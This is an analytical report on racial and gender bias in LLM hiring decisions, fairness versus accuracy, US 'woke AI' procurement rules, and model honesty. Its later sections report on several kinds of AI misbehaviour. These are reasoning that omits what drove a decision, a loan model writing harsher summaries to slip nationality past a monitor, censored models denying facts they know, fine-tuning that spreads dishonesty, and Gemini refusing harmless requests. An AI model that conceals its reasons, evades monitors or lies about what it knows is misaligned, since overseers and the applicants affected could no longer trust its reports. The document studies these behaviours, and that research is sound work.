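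The preference varied with what was on the résumé. Aligned models gave women, Black people and disabled people more credit for the same skills, but judged them more harshly when the résumé showed no work experience. Some human employers do the same when they use group membership to fill in missing information. Wang, Shen and Thaler could not tell whether the models' beliefs about the groups were accurate.

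In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) compared 14 models released between 2023 and 2026, using 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest, invited White applicants 2.1 percentage points more often than Black ones. Human employers in a large field experiment had shown a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. Every later model either had no significant racial gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 points. The gender results followed the same pattern, with advantages for women of up to 5.8 points.

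GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender. This is encouraging, but the prompt didn't describe a company culture or ask the model to be selective, so it resembled the simple tests in which Karvonen and Marks had found little bias.

The direction of the bias varies between models. Nguyen and Tan's Gemma 2B favoured White and Asian applicants over Black and Latino ones. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an audit by Wilson and Caliskan in which embedding-based résumé retrieval software favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes preferences for women across many models, with an exception that may come from the wording of the task and the job advertisement.

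A model can also favour a group in one decision and disadvantage it in another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as an otherwise identical man and rated her as more qualified, yet they recommended paying her less, with some suggesting about 89 cents for each dollar offered to the man. A higher estimate of her ability could explain the hiring but not the lower pay. The models may have learned what women usually earn and treated it as what this woman should earn.

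Evidence is mixed on whether newer models still show more implicit than explicit bias. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Redirected, Not Removed* that models declined to choose between Indian castes for a leadership role but reliably chose "Brahmin" to complete a sentence about a pure and sacred person. But their results for GPT-5.4-mini do not fit Sun's pattern. When asked directly to choose between groups, it refused 23% of the time, and these refusals hid explicit bias, since it gave the stereotyped answer whenever it did choose. When completing sentences, it rarely refused, and 57% of its answers were stereotyped.

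### What the written reasoning leaves out

Reading a model's reasons may not help an employer catch a biased decision. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning of three commercial models for mentions of race or gender in settings with clear gaps between groups, and had GPT-4o review it too, but found none. They then looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, which reasons at length before answering, changed its decision when the name changed. Its reasoning never mentioned race or gender either.

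In one case, the model accepted "Tamika Williams", citing 20 years' experience, an engineering degree and leadership. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, citing a mostly military background and a lack of experience at modern technology companies. Both replies listed much the same strengths and weaknesses, and each would look sensible on its own.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this kind of check. A language model proposed features that might influence a decision and rewrote each application with and without each one. The researchers looked for features that changed decisions but appeared as a reason in at most 30% of those cases. On Karvonen and Marks's résumés, such features shifted decisions by about 3 to 5 percentage points in all seven models they tested, and every race or gender gap favoured Black or female applicants.

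Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its reasoning, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. Grok sometimes treated an applicant's background as an advantage and sometimes called it irrelevant. But its hiring decisions also had racial gaps of about 3 points that its reasoning didn't mention, so mentioning race more often did not make its decisions neutral.

Reasoning can change a decision even if it leaves out some of the causes. When Karvonen and Marks asked commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning, the gap that had appeared with details about Meta in the prompt disappeared. It returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates.

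*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) found a similarly uneven effect in word association tests covering 15 stereotypes. The tests are scored from −1 to 1, with 0 as neutral. Switching on reasoning lowered the score from 0.59 to 0.18 in Claude Opus 4.1, but hardly changed it in Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. OpenAI's o3, which reasons, scored 0.13 and GPT-4.1, which does not, scored 0.41, although the two models may differ in other ways.

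Reasoning did not weaken every association. Apsel and Jones tested words such as "cause", which is neutral but often appears near bad things, and reasoning made no significant difference. They suggest that reasoning may bring in values the model learned in training, which would apply to stereotypes but not to ordinary patterns of word use. This fits the idea that a model has to notice race before its training against stereotypes takes effect. Reasoning had the largest effect on associations between race and guilt and the smallest on those about skin tone, where words such as "dark" and "light" have other common meanings.

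### A failure or a safety margin?

Whether the hiring gaps count as a failure of training depends partly on what the developers wanted. A company has good reason to fear headlines about a model that rejects Black or female applicants. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. A small, unstated preference for Black or female applicants could serve as a margin of safety. If developers wanted that margin, or did not mind it, the preference's absence from the model's reasoning would be weaker evidence that models hide behaviour their developers have tried to prevent.

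The opposing view is that developers expected the model to learn prejudice from its pretraining data, trained against it and created a preference the other way. Their methods may be too crude to remove one bias without introducing the opposite one. An employer can face a discrimination claim whichever group its software favours, so customers have reason to want software that favours neither. Developers may also not have targeted prejudice at all, and the preference may have come along with other traits that post-training encourages.

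The penalty for disabled applicants is evidence against a deliberate margin in favor of legally protected groups, since US law protects disabled people too. The lower pay recommended for women is also evidence against it, because that would be an odd goal. Wang, Shen and Thaler offer a more mundane explanation for the disability penalty, which is that conversations arguing for equal standing were 40% less common for disabled people than for racial groups in the safety portion of Olmo 3's post-training data.

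OpenAI's models favoured White applicants in 2023, slightly favoured Black applicants in 2024, and showed no significant gap in 2026. This looks more like an overcorrection that was later fixed than a gap OpenAI meant to keep, although three models are weak evidence of a trend. Intended or not, the gap is a failure for the employer if the prompt explicitly told the model not to favour any group.

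## Should a model be made to disbelieve a pattern that is accurate?

Fairness and accuracy appear to conflict when good evidence supports an unfair belief about a person. Basu, in *The Specter of Normative Conflict*, imagines a restaurant where most of the valets are Black because of past discrimination. A diner in a hurry assumes that a Black man standing outside is a valet and hands him the car keys, but the man is another diner. It seems wrong to assume this about someone because of his skin colour. Yet ignoring strong evidence also seems mistaken, like planning a picnic when the forecast gives a 90% chance of rain.

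The same conflict can arise for a model, because its training data record the results of past injustice. Suppose members of group B succeed less often in a job because they have had fewer chances to train for it. A developer who made a hiring model believe otherwise would give it a false belief for the sake of fairness.

### Does the evidence support the belief?

Some of these conflicts come from misreading the statistics. Basu supposes that 90% of the valets are Black and wrongly infers that a Black man outside is very likely to be a valet. If nine of the ten valets are Black men and 21 other Black men are waiting for their cars, only 9 of the 30 Black men outside, or 30%, are valets. A model that confused the two percentages would have a false belief, and correcting it would make the model both fairer and more accurate.

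Basu's argument needs only one case where the inference is sound, though, and one from the philosopher Tamar Gendler comes closer to that. Two members of a Washington club are looking for someone to take their coat-check ticket. All the staff are Black and very few members are, so one of the two mistakes a well-dressed Black man for an employee. Gendler, who based the case on the autobiography of the historian John Hope Franklin, thinks that people in a society divided by race in this way face an unsolvable dilemma. They must either ignore useful information or use it and treat some people unjustly.

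Jennifer Saul, another philosopher, objects that this makes opponents of racism look irrational and supports the story that they refuse to face uncomfortable truths. Her objection is a reason to look for a way out of the dilemma, but it doesn't show that one exists.

### Can a belief wrong someone?

Basu and Mark Schroeder have argued that people can wrong each other just by what they believe, even if they never act on or reveal the belief. The man outside the restaurant seems to have a complaint no matter how good the diner's statistics were. People want others to relate to them as persons, not to predict them the way an astronomer predicts a planet's path.

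In *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, Ma and Valton (2023) extend this idea to machines. They define belief by how a system tends to reason and act, and they think their argument would mostly still hold if current systems had only "belief-like states". Their main example is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. It gave an 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, and a 3 to Vernon Prater, a White man whose record included two armed robberies. Ma and Valton argue that the score itself wronged Borden, in addition to any harm from a longer sentence.

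If they are right, an accurate but unflattering estimate could wrong applicants from group B even if the hiring model invited them as often as anyone else. The developer would then have to change the belief, because changing the model's decisions would not be enough.

However, these examples do not separate the belief from its use. The diner acts on the belief by handing over the keys, and COMPAS produces scores for courts to read. Borden's score also looks badly supported by the two defendants' records, so someone who cared only about evidence would object to it too. A better test would be an accurate estimate that nobody sees and that influences nothing. It is much less clear that such an estimate wrongs anyone. Ma and Valton leave open whether a program can wrong people, and for now they hold its designers or deployers responsible.

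They also suggest that a system can owe people certain beliefs. For example, a program that treats low self-esteem may owe it to a patient to believe that the patient can get better. But a program that speaks encouragingly and keeps an accurate estimate of the patient's chances might help more, since a low estimate would be a reason to try a different treatment.

### Do higher stakes require more evidence?

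Basu's own answer is moral encroachment, the view that a belief needs more evidence when holding it risks wronging someone. It builds on the familiar idea that a belief needs more evidence when the practical stakes are higher. Suppose your wife thinks the bank is open on Saturdays. Her word is enough if you can pay in your cheque at any time, but not if you will be charged overdraft fees unless you pay it in before Monday. The evidence is the same in both cases, but a mistake would do more harm in the second. Courts likewise demand more proof for a criminal conviction than for a civil claim. On this view, the diner was not justified in believing that the man was a valet, so fairness and accuracy never conflicted.

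Basu acknowledges several problems with this view. If beliefs about Black men need more evidence, people can form beliefs about White men more freely, which also seems unfair. Basu replies that moral considerations can also lower the standard, for instance when people routinely dismiss what victims of assault say. But then someone has to decide when to raise or lower it, and could manipulate it to reach a preferred conclusion. Following the view in everyday life would also be difficult, which Basu accepts because morality is demanding.

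Another of Basu's examples suggests that the kind of evidence may matter more than the amount. A bus hits your car at night, and 80% of the buses in town belong to the Blue Bus Company. A civil court requires only that your claim is more likely true than not, yet it will not find the company liable on this statistic alone. You would have a better chance with an eyewitness who was less than 80% reliable. The stakes are the same either way, so the important difference seems to be that the eyewitness's testimony is about this particular bus. Similarly, an applicant's work sample is evidence about the applicant in a way that a group average is not.

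Moral encroachment is also harder to apply to a model that estimates probabilities, because philosophers developed it mainly for yes-or-no beliefs, such as "he is a valet". With such a model, a developer can leave the estimate unchanged and require a higher probability of failure before the model rejects someone.

Ma and Valton argue that moral considerations should affect the estimates too, including the COMPAS scores. In their view, an algorithm should need stronger evidence to predict terminal cancer than to predict a cold. But if the stakes change the estimate, a doctor cannot tell how much of it reflects evidence rather than caution. A doctor who then adds the usual caution will count the stakes twice. For a model that reports probabilities, then, moral encroachment is mainly a reason to collect more evidence or change the threshold.

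### Should belief simply follow the evidence?

The remaining position is that beliefs should follow the evidence and only their use is open to moral criticism. Its classic defence is an 1877 essay by the mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford. In it, a shipowner suspects that an old ship needs repairs, but talks himself out of his doubts and sincerely comes to believe it is safe. The ship sinks and its passengers die. Clifford holds the owner guilty of their deaths, and would hold him just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to believe it was safe.

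This argument applies to comforting beliefs as well as hostile ones. A developer who dislikes the fact that two groups have different rates of a disease, and so trains a model to believe the rates are the same, is behaving rather like the shipowner, because other people will rely on that belief.

One reply, from the philosopher Mark Nelson, is that evidence permits beliefs but never requires them. If you had to believe everything your evidence supports, believing p would oblige you to believe "p or q", "p or q or r" and so on without end. Ma and Valton answer that machines have more memory and processing power than people, so they may have a greater duty to form beliefs.

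Even if Nelson is right, the argument only excuses a model for having no belief. It could justify filtering out employment figures for group B so that the model has no view on how the group performs, but not training the model on synthetic documents that falsely state that both groups do equally well.

Following the evidence also means asking what a figure measures. Silk (2024), in *Should AI Reflect Us as We Are*, gives the example of crime data from biased policing. Such data may accurately show where police recorded crimes but be a poor guide to where people committed them. A model that learned to treat the records with suspicion would be following the evidence more closely.

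### A medical test

A model that lacks an accurate belief about groups can make mistakes in medicine. Suppose a condition affects 2% of group A and 6% of group B. A test detects 90% of the people who have the condition (its sensitivity) and wrongly gives a positive result for 10% of those who do not. The table shows the expected test results for 1,000 people from each group.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
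|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Have the condition | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Have it and test positive | 18 | 54 | 72 |
| Do not have it but test positive | 98 | 94 | 192 |
| Risk after a positive result | 15.5% | 36.5% | 27.3% |

The risk is the number of correct positive results divided by all positive results, so for group A it is 18/(18 + 98), or 15.5%. A model that has only the pooled rate of 4% will estimate a risk of about 27% for everyone who tests positive, which is right on average but wrong for each group.

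Suppose doctors recommend a biopsy when the risk is at least 30%. If they use the group rates, they offer one to the 148 people in group B who test positive and find 54 cases. If they use the pooled rate, they offer it to nobody and miss all 54. If the threshold is 20% instead, doctors using the pooled rate offer a biopsy to 116 people in group A, although their risk is below the threshold.

Giving the model a false belief can be worse than leaving it ignorant. Suppose a developer makes it believe that group B's rate is also 2%. It will then estimate a 15.5% risk for everyone with a positive result. That is below the 20% threshold, so nobody in group B will be offered a biopsy, including the people the ignorant model would have referred.

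Group rates still have limitations, which are reasons to improve the model's beliefs rather than remove them. If the difference between the groups comes from exposure to a chemical at work, asking patients about the exposure will give better estimates than asking which group they belong to. The recorded rate for group B may also be too low if its members see doctors less often.

A hiring model could use an accurate average in the same calculation, but there the estimate helps the employer and hurts the applicant from group B, whereas an accurate medical estimate helps the patient from group B. Rejecting applicants also denies them experience, which helps keep their group's average low, while diagnosing patients does not make their group less healthy. And an employer can usually learn more about an applicant directly, through a work sample or a trial period.

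It would be objectionable for an employer to use the medical belief to reject people from group B because they are likely to take more sick leave. The belief would be just as accurate as before, so the objection must be to its use. This is a strong reason to let a model keep accurate beliefs and restrict what it does with them. The Supreme Court took this approach to life expectancy in *Manhart*.

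### The debiasing dilemma

Deery and Bailey (2022), in *The Bias Dilemma*, describe a similar choice for language models. They distinguish descriptive accuracy (representing the world as it is) from normative correctness (representing it as it ought to be). A camera should be descriptively accurate. They imagine one, the iBlur, that would be useless for identifying a robber because it blurs anything morally objectionable. But people should not make sexist remarks just because such remarks are common.

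They give playful names to the four combinations:

| | Unbiased outputs | Biased outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | Utopia-land | Dilemma-land |
| Inaccurate model | Fantasy-land | Disaster-land |

The dilemma arises only when a model's outputs are biased because the model is accurate. Removing the bias then hides information that people could use to recognise and correct an injustice, but keeping it risks spreading the bias. Deery and Bailey discuss image searches for "CEO". In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, and Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women. The change might encourage girls who see the pictures, but it could also make people think the inequality has gone. Deery and Bailey doubt that the search results were accurate to begin with, so they treat this as an idealised case.

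They prefer to leave the model accurate and control its outputs, with rules that depend on the task. Software that transcribes a sexist speech has to reproduce it, or listeners could not hold the speaker to account. A translation system has slightly more freedom, and a system that writes photo captions has more still. A chatbot asked how obedient a wife should be must not answer with a sexist sentence, even one that transcription software would be right to record.

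One objection is that the models are not accurate. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argue that training data underrepresent marginalised people and overrepresent racist and misogynistic writing. Deery and Bailey reply that historical bias would remain even in a model trained on everything anyone had ever said or written.

That reply exposes an ambiguity in their use of "accurate", by which they mostly mean accurate about how people use language. A model can be right about how people talk about nurses but wrong about nurses themselves. Correcting its beliefs about nurses need not remove its knowledge of how people talk. If a model can represent both, the dilemma remains only for patterns that are true of the world.

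Controlling outputs has its own difficulties, as one of Deery and Bailey's examples shows. Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she". In 2018, Google Translate began to offer both versions of short sentences such as "O bir doktor" ("He/She is a doctor"). This correction worked when the person's gender was unknown, but it failed when Deery and Bailey translated a Turkish passage about John's brother, who is a nurse. The system wrote "She is a nurse", although the context showed that the pronoun should be "he".

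### Google's Gemini images

In February 2024, Google's Gemini app began generating images of people. The app applied a correction that failed in the opposite way, by overriding the context. According to Silk, users who asked for German soldiers in 1943 got people of several ethnicities in Nazi uniforms, and a request for a medieval British king gave similarly inaccurate results. Google paused the feature within three weeks of its launch.

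In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a senior vice president at Google explained that the company had tuned Gemini's image generation to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players or someone walking a dog probably do not want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

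Google describes changing what the feature produced, not what the underlying image model had learned about history. This action-level correction still gave users false information. A varied set of dog walkers misrepresents nothing, because the request concerns no particular person or place, but a picture of soldiers in 1943 can misrepresent the past. Leaving a model's beliefs alone therefore preserves accuracy only if the correction is limited to cases where the facts allow it.

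### The US order on "woke AI"

The Gemini case seems to have influenced American policy. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). One of its examples is an unnamed AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images. The order attributes these changes to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of accuracy.

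The order covers only language models that federal agencies buy. Its "truth-seeking" condition requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Its "ideological neutrality" condition bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. A vendor that fails to fix a violation can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

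The order counts "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex" as DEI, so training a model to deny an accurate group difference would probably break the rules. But it also counts incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI. This fits poorly with truth-seeking, because whether unfair treatment helped produce a group's average is partly a factual question. A model that reported the average but avoided discussing its causes would give a misleading picture of the group.

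The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the detailed rules that December. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires agencies to ask vendors for basic documentation and a way for users to report violations. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as comparisons of a model's answers to paired political questions. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. National security systems are exempt, and the memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026), in *Lawfare*, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

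By October 2026, agencies were applying the order in different ways. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, softened its contract clause after public comments. As Will reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), the final version mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and removes the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately. The government can test models for bias, truthfulness and unsolicited ideological content, and can suspend their use at any time. Contractors are liable for removal costs only up to 25% of the value of the affected order.

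The clause took effect on 19 October, though formal rulemaking is still to follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Pentagon kept closer to the original wording. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a 20 October memo that gives purchasing staff contract templates for both principles and says compliance with the White House directives is mandatory.

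The order does not require a model to act on every accurate statistic it has learned. It lists discrimination by race or sex among the faults it is meant to keep out of federal systems, so a vendor could supply a hiring model that reports group averages accurately when asked but ignores them when screening applicants.

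## Does acting or speaking against its beliefs make a model dishonest?

A hiring model that reports group averages when asked, but ignores them when screening applicants, has a belief it does not act on. Whether this makes it dishonest is separate from whether it is accurate, because a statement is honest if it matches what the speaker believes and accurate if it matches the world.

A speaker's honesty doesn't depend on whether the statement is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) takes an example from Jean-Paul Sartre's short story *The Wall*. A prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, although he believes the comrade is staying with cousins. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery. On the traditional definition, the prisoner lied even though his statement was true.

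That definition requires the speaker to make a statement, believe it to be false, address it to another person, and intend that person to believe it. *Lying and Deception* explains that several philosophers now argue that lying does not require an intention to deceive. Researchers who study language models often leave this requirement out too, since a model's intentions are even harder to establish than its beliefs. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a false statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false. In this report, a lie is any statement that contradicts what the model believes, including true statements like the prisoner's.

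### Five cases

Suppose the hiring model estimates a 60% chance of success for an applicant from group A and 50% for an applicant from group B with the same application. A developer who objects to this could end up with a model that does any of the following.

| What the model does | Example | Is it a lie? | Does it mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not use the belief | Invites both groups at the same rate | No | Only if the employer reads an invitation as an estimate |
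| Declines to state the belief | "I don't comment on group averages" | No | Usually not |
| Denies the belief | "I expect both groups to do equally well" | Yes | Yes, about its own estimate |
| Gives a false reason | Cites a lack of experience when group membership decided the case | Only if the model knows the real reason | Yes |
| States an implanted falsehood | "Both groups do equally well", which it now believes | No | Yes, about the world |

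Failing to act on a belief is not a lie, because lying requires a statement. A juror who disregards inadmissible evidence and votes to acquit has not claimed that the defendant is innocent. An invitation to an interview also states no probability. But suppose the developer has trained the model to show a "chance of success" of 60% for both applicants in the employer's software. That score is a statement, and for the applicant from group B it is a lie. The developer could have produced the same invitations honestly by changing the threshold for inviting applicants.

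Leaving something out is not a lie on the traditional definition either, though some writers count withholding information with the intent to deceive as lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a dispute about whether deception must create a false belief or can also mean keeping someone from a true one. An open refusal is hard to call deceptive on any of these views, since the employer knows that something is missing and can look for it elsewhere. It is less clear that a written assessment is honest if it omits the estimate without saying so. If the model replies "I have no information about that", it denies having the belief rather than declining to state it.

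Denial is the clearest lie of the five. It is still a lie if the generalisation about group B is false but the model believes it. A developer who trains such a model to say that the groups do equally well makes its statements more accurate but less honest. Convention might sometimes excuse a denial. A servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home", meaning only that she does not want company, is not lying if the visitor understands the phrase that way. A stock disclaimer could work similarly if users knew that the developer required it, but most users have no reason to suspect this.

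It is harder to say whether a model is dishonest when it gives a false reason for a decision. When a model in Karvonen and Marks's experiments rejected "Todd Baker" but not "Tamika Williams", the military background it cited was real. People can also mislead each other with true statements. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies truthfully that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but she went on a date with him the night before. Unlike Mary, who knows what she is hiding, the hiring model may not know that the name affected its decision.

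*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) explains how this can happen when a model gives its reasons after a decision. The decision is already in the text the model is continuing, so the model may produce a rationale that fits it, whatever the actual cause was. Such an explanation is a confabulation, and it misleads the employer as much as a lie would.

A model that sincerely states an implanted falsehood is not lying, but the developer may be. The encyclopedia notes that people can lie through intermediaries that are not persons, for example by entering false answers at a cash machine. A developer who trains a model to believe a claim they know is false, so that users will believe it too, is doing something similar.

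### When does a falsehood count as deception?

Definitions of deception differ mainly in what they require to happen inside the model. Smith and colleagues are interested in strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. They compare it with simpler kinds found in animals. A stick insect fools predators just by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any thought of what its owner will believe. A poker player's bluff, by contrast, is strategic because the player chooses it for its effect on the opponent's beliefs.

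For Shkolnikov, deceit likewise requires an intention to mislead and an objective that the deceit serves, which someone else may have supplied. To show that outputs alone can't establish deceit, Shkolnikov imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and conceals the trade. Anyone who judged only these outputs would call the program deceitful, although it conceals the trade only because of a coin flip.

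Smith and colleagues discuss a case similar to the hiring example. One copy of a model summarised loan applications, and another read the summaries and made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. It might have been planning to get the information past the monitor, or it might have just picked up a habit of writing more harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, because the training task was so narrow.

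Shkolnikov suggests checking whether a model's preference for a falsehood depends on what it gains by misleading someone. A developer could apply this to the hiring model by sometimes telling it that nobody will read its reasons. If it mentioned group membership only then, it would probably be concealing something. If its reasons stayed the same, it would more likely be repeating a habit or confabulating. Either way, the rejected applicant would still get a false explanation.

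### Models that deny facts they know

Political censorship is a real example of trained denial. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or deny certain facts about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied two such models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The models often gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones, which suggests that they had the knowledge even when they answered falsely.

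The researchers started with 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 of these to adjust their methods and 90 for the test. To establish what a good answer should contain, they asked GPT-4.1 mini, which isn't censored on these topics, each question 20 times. They kept the facts that appeared in at least three answers and that another model confirmed, which left more than 1,500 reference facts.

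They then tried to get the models to answer truthfully, using changes to the prompt, different ways of generating text, steering, and further training on honest answers. Most methods helped. Over ten attempts per question, the smaller model revealed 26% of the reference facts before the honesty training and 73% after it. The training examples contained nothing about the censored topics, so the facts must have been in the model already. Some methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none removed all the false answers.

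When the researchers presented the censored models' own answers as another model's work, the models judged the answers' accuracy surprisingly well, nearly matching GPT-4.1 mini. Asking a model directly whether its last answer contained inaccuracies worked less well. Qwen3-32B reported errors in some truthful answers, and the smaller model reported them more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

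This is good evidence that the censorship changed what the models say more than what they believe. It is slightly weaker evidence that they lie, because Cooney and colleagues call a false statement a lie only if the model believes otherwise in the same context. A model that judges an answer later, under a different description, is in a new context. The researchers also trained probes on unrelated statements, and these detected many of the false answers from the models' activations on those answers. This suggests that the models represented the answers as false while giving them. For the smaller model, the probes were about as accurate as asking it to judge the answers, but for Qwen3-32B they were less accurate.

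The questions were also the ones that had produced the most inaccurate answers, so the results do not show how often these models make false statements in general. They do suggest that if a developer rewarded the hiring model for denying any difference between the groups, the old estimate would probably remain in the model, and users who worded their requests differently might still get it.

### Does trained dishonesty spread?

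Training a model to deny one belief would be more worrying if it also made the model less honest about everything else. Research on emergent misalignment makes this plausible.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instruction data mixed with a small amount of bad medical advice. They measured honesty with the MASK test, which compares what a model says in a neutral conversation with what it says under pressure, such as when it plays a salesperson whose product has a dangerous fault. With one bad answer for every 100 ordinary examples, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score was 25% below the original model's and more than 30% below that of a model fine-tuned on the ordinary examples alone. The drop for Llama-3.1-8B was only 8%.

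A second test, which checks whether answers contradict the model's own reasoning, gave mixed results. In Qwen, deception rose from 18.9% with no bad advice to 22.8% with 2% bad advice and 26.3% with 20%. In Llama, it started at 25.7%, fell to 21.1% with 5% bad advice, rose to 30.6% with 30%, and fell to 26.7% with 50%. The effect seems to depend heavily on the model and the test.

There is also some doubt about what MASK measures. When Smith and colleagues asked Google's models about its scenarios, the more capable ones judged most of them much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them, and it answered one as if it were writing fiction, describing its character's posture. A model whose score falls may have become more willing to play a role. It is unclear how far this applies to the small models Hu and colleagues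 tested.

Their training data was harmful advice, which is also quite different from a polite denial that two groups perform differently. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested something closer to an ordinary commercial bias. Training models to favour a company did not significantly increase how often they lied when they had an incentive to. Training on examples graded for deception did not clearly make lies more frequent either, but it made them more successful. A developer who only counts lies would miss that change. This study too covered only a few models.

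Training a model to be honest about its factual answers can also make it more honest about its goals. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. After each answer the user asked whether it was true, and the model learned to reply honestly. They then gave the model long tasks with a goal it was told to keep secret, such as getting a user's email address while acting as a tutor. When asked, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having the goal. The trained version nearly always admitted it, and rarely confessed to a goal it did not have.

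The researchers then tested whether the admissions had to match the truth or the model's beliefs. In most of the training data the two agreed, so they looked for very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in ten out of ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. They trained one version of the model to call the correct answers true, against its beliefs, and another to call its own wrong answers true, in line with its beliefs. Most of the wider honesty disappeared when the admissions matched the truth but not the model's beliefs, and much of it, though not all, came back when they matched its beliefs.

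This matters when an objectionable pattern is false. Suppose the hiring model wrongly believes that group B does worse, and the developer trains it to say that the groups do equally well. The model would then be saying something true that it does not believe. Based on this experiment, the developer should not expect such training to teach the model honesty in general. The experiment does not show that the training would make the model lie more elsewhere, and finding out would need a separate test.

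The experiment has other limitations. The secret goals came from the prompt and not from training, and an instruction may be easier for a model to report when it is still in the prompt. The training also made GPT-4.1 less likely to follow the developer's instructions when they conflicted with the user's, from 72% of cases to 61%. Some of the confessions may therefore reflect a weaker tendency to obey the demand for secrecy. And although the model became more honest about its conduct, it still pursued its secret goals as successfully as before.

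### Trained denials of consciousness

Some people think that developers already train commercial models in a damaging form of dishonesty by teaching them to deny being conscious. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) makes this case using 4,595 conversations with 115 models. DeTure asked each model what creative writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment, had it respond to that prompt, and then asked it to describe and rate the quality of its thinking. The models denied having preferences in 11.4% of the opening replies and denied having experiences in 18% of the final ones. Qwen 3.5 models denied both in 82–95% of conversations, while Llama models almost never did, which suggests that much of the difference comes from how developers train their models.

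DeTure argues that a model that claims to have no preferences but then produces writing that seems to express them has learned to misreport its own states. If dishonesty spreads as Hu and colleagues describe, the model's reports about its intentions and safety would also become less trustworthy.

This is weak evidence that trained dishonesty spreads. A denial of consciousness is a lie only if the model believes it is conscious, and nobody has established that these models do. DeTure acknowledges that there is no ground truth and that the benchmark measures coherence, not accuracy. Choosing a writing prompt on request may show only that the model can follow the request. Models that denied having preferences also chose prompts about consciousness less often than the others (30.8% against 53.2%), which is hard to reconcile with the claim that training suppresses only their vocabulary. Most importantly,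 DeTure did not measure whether the models that denied more were less honest about anything else, and proposed this as future work.

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) tries to get closer to what models represent by suppressing features in Llama 3.3 70B that are related to deception and role-play. With these features suppressed, the model almost always claimed to be conscious, and strengthening them made such claims rare. Changing the features also affected how accurately the model answered questions about common misconceptions. These results do not show what the model believes about itself. Its denials of consciousness may be dishonest, but the features cover role-play as well as deception, and changing them could make a model more willing to assert all sorts of things.

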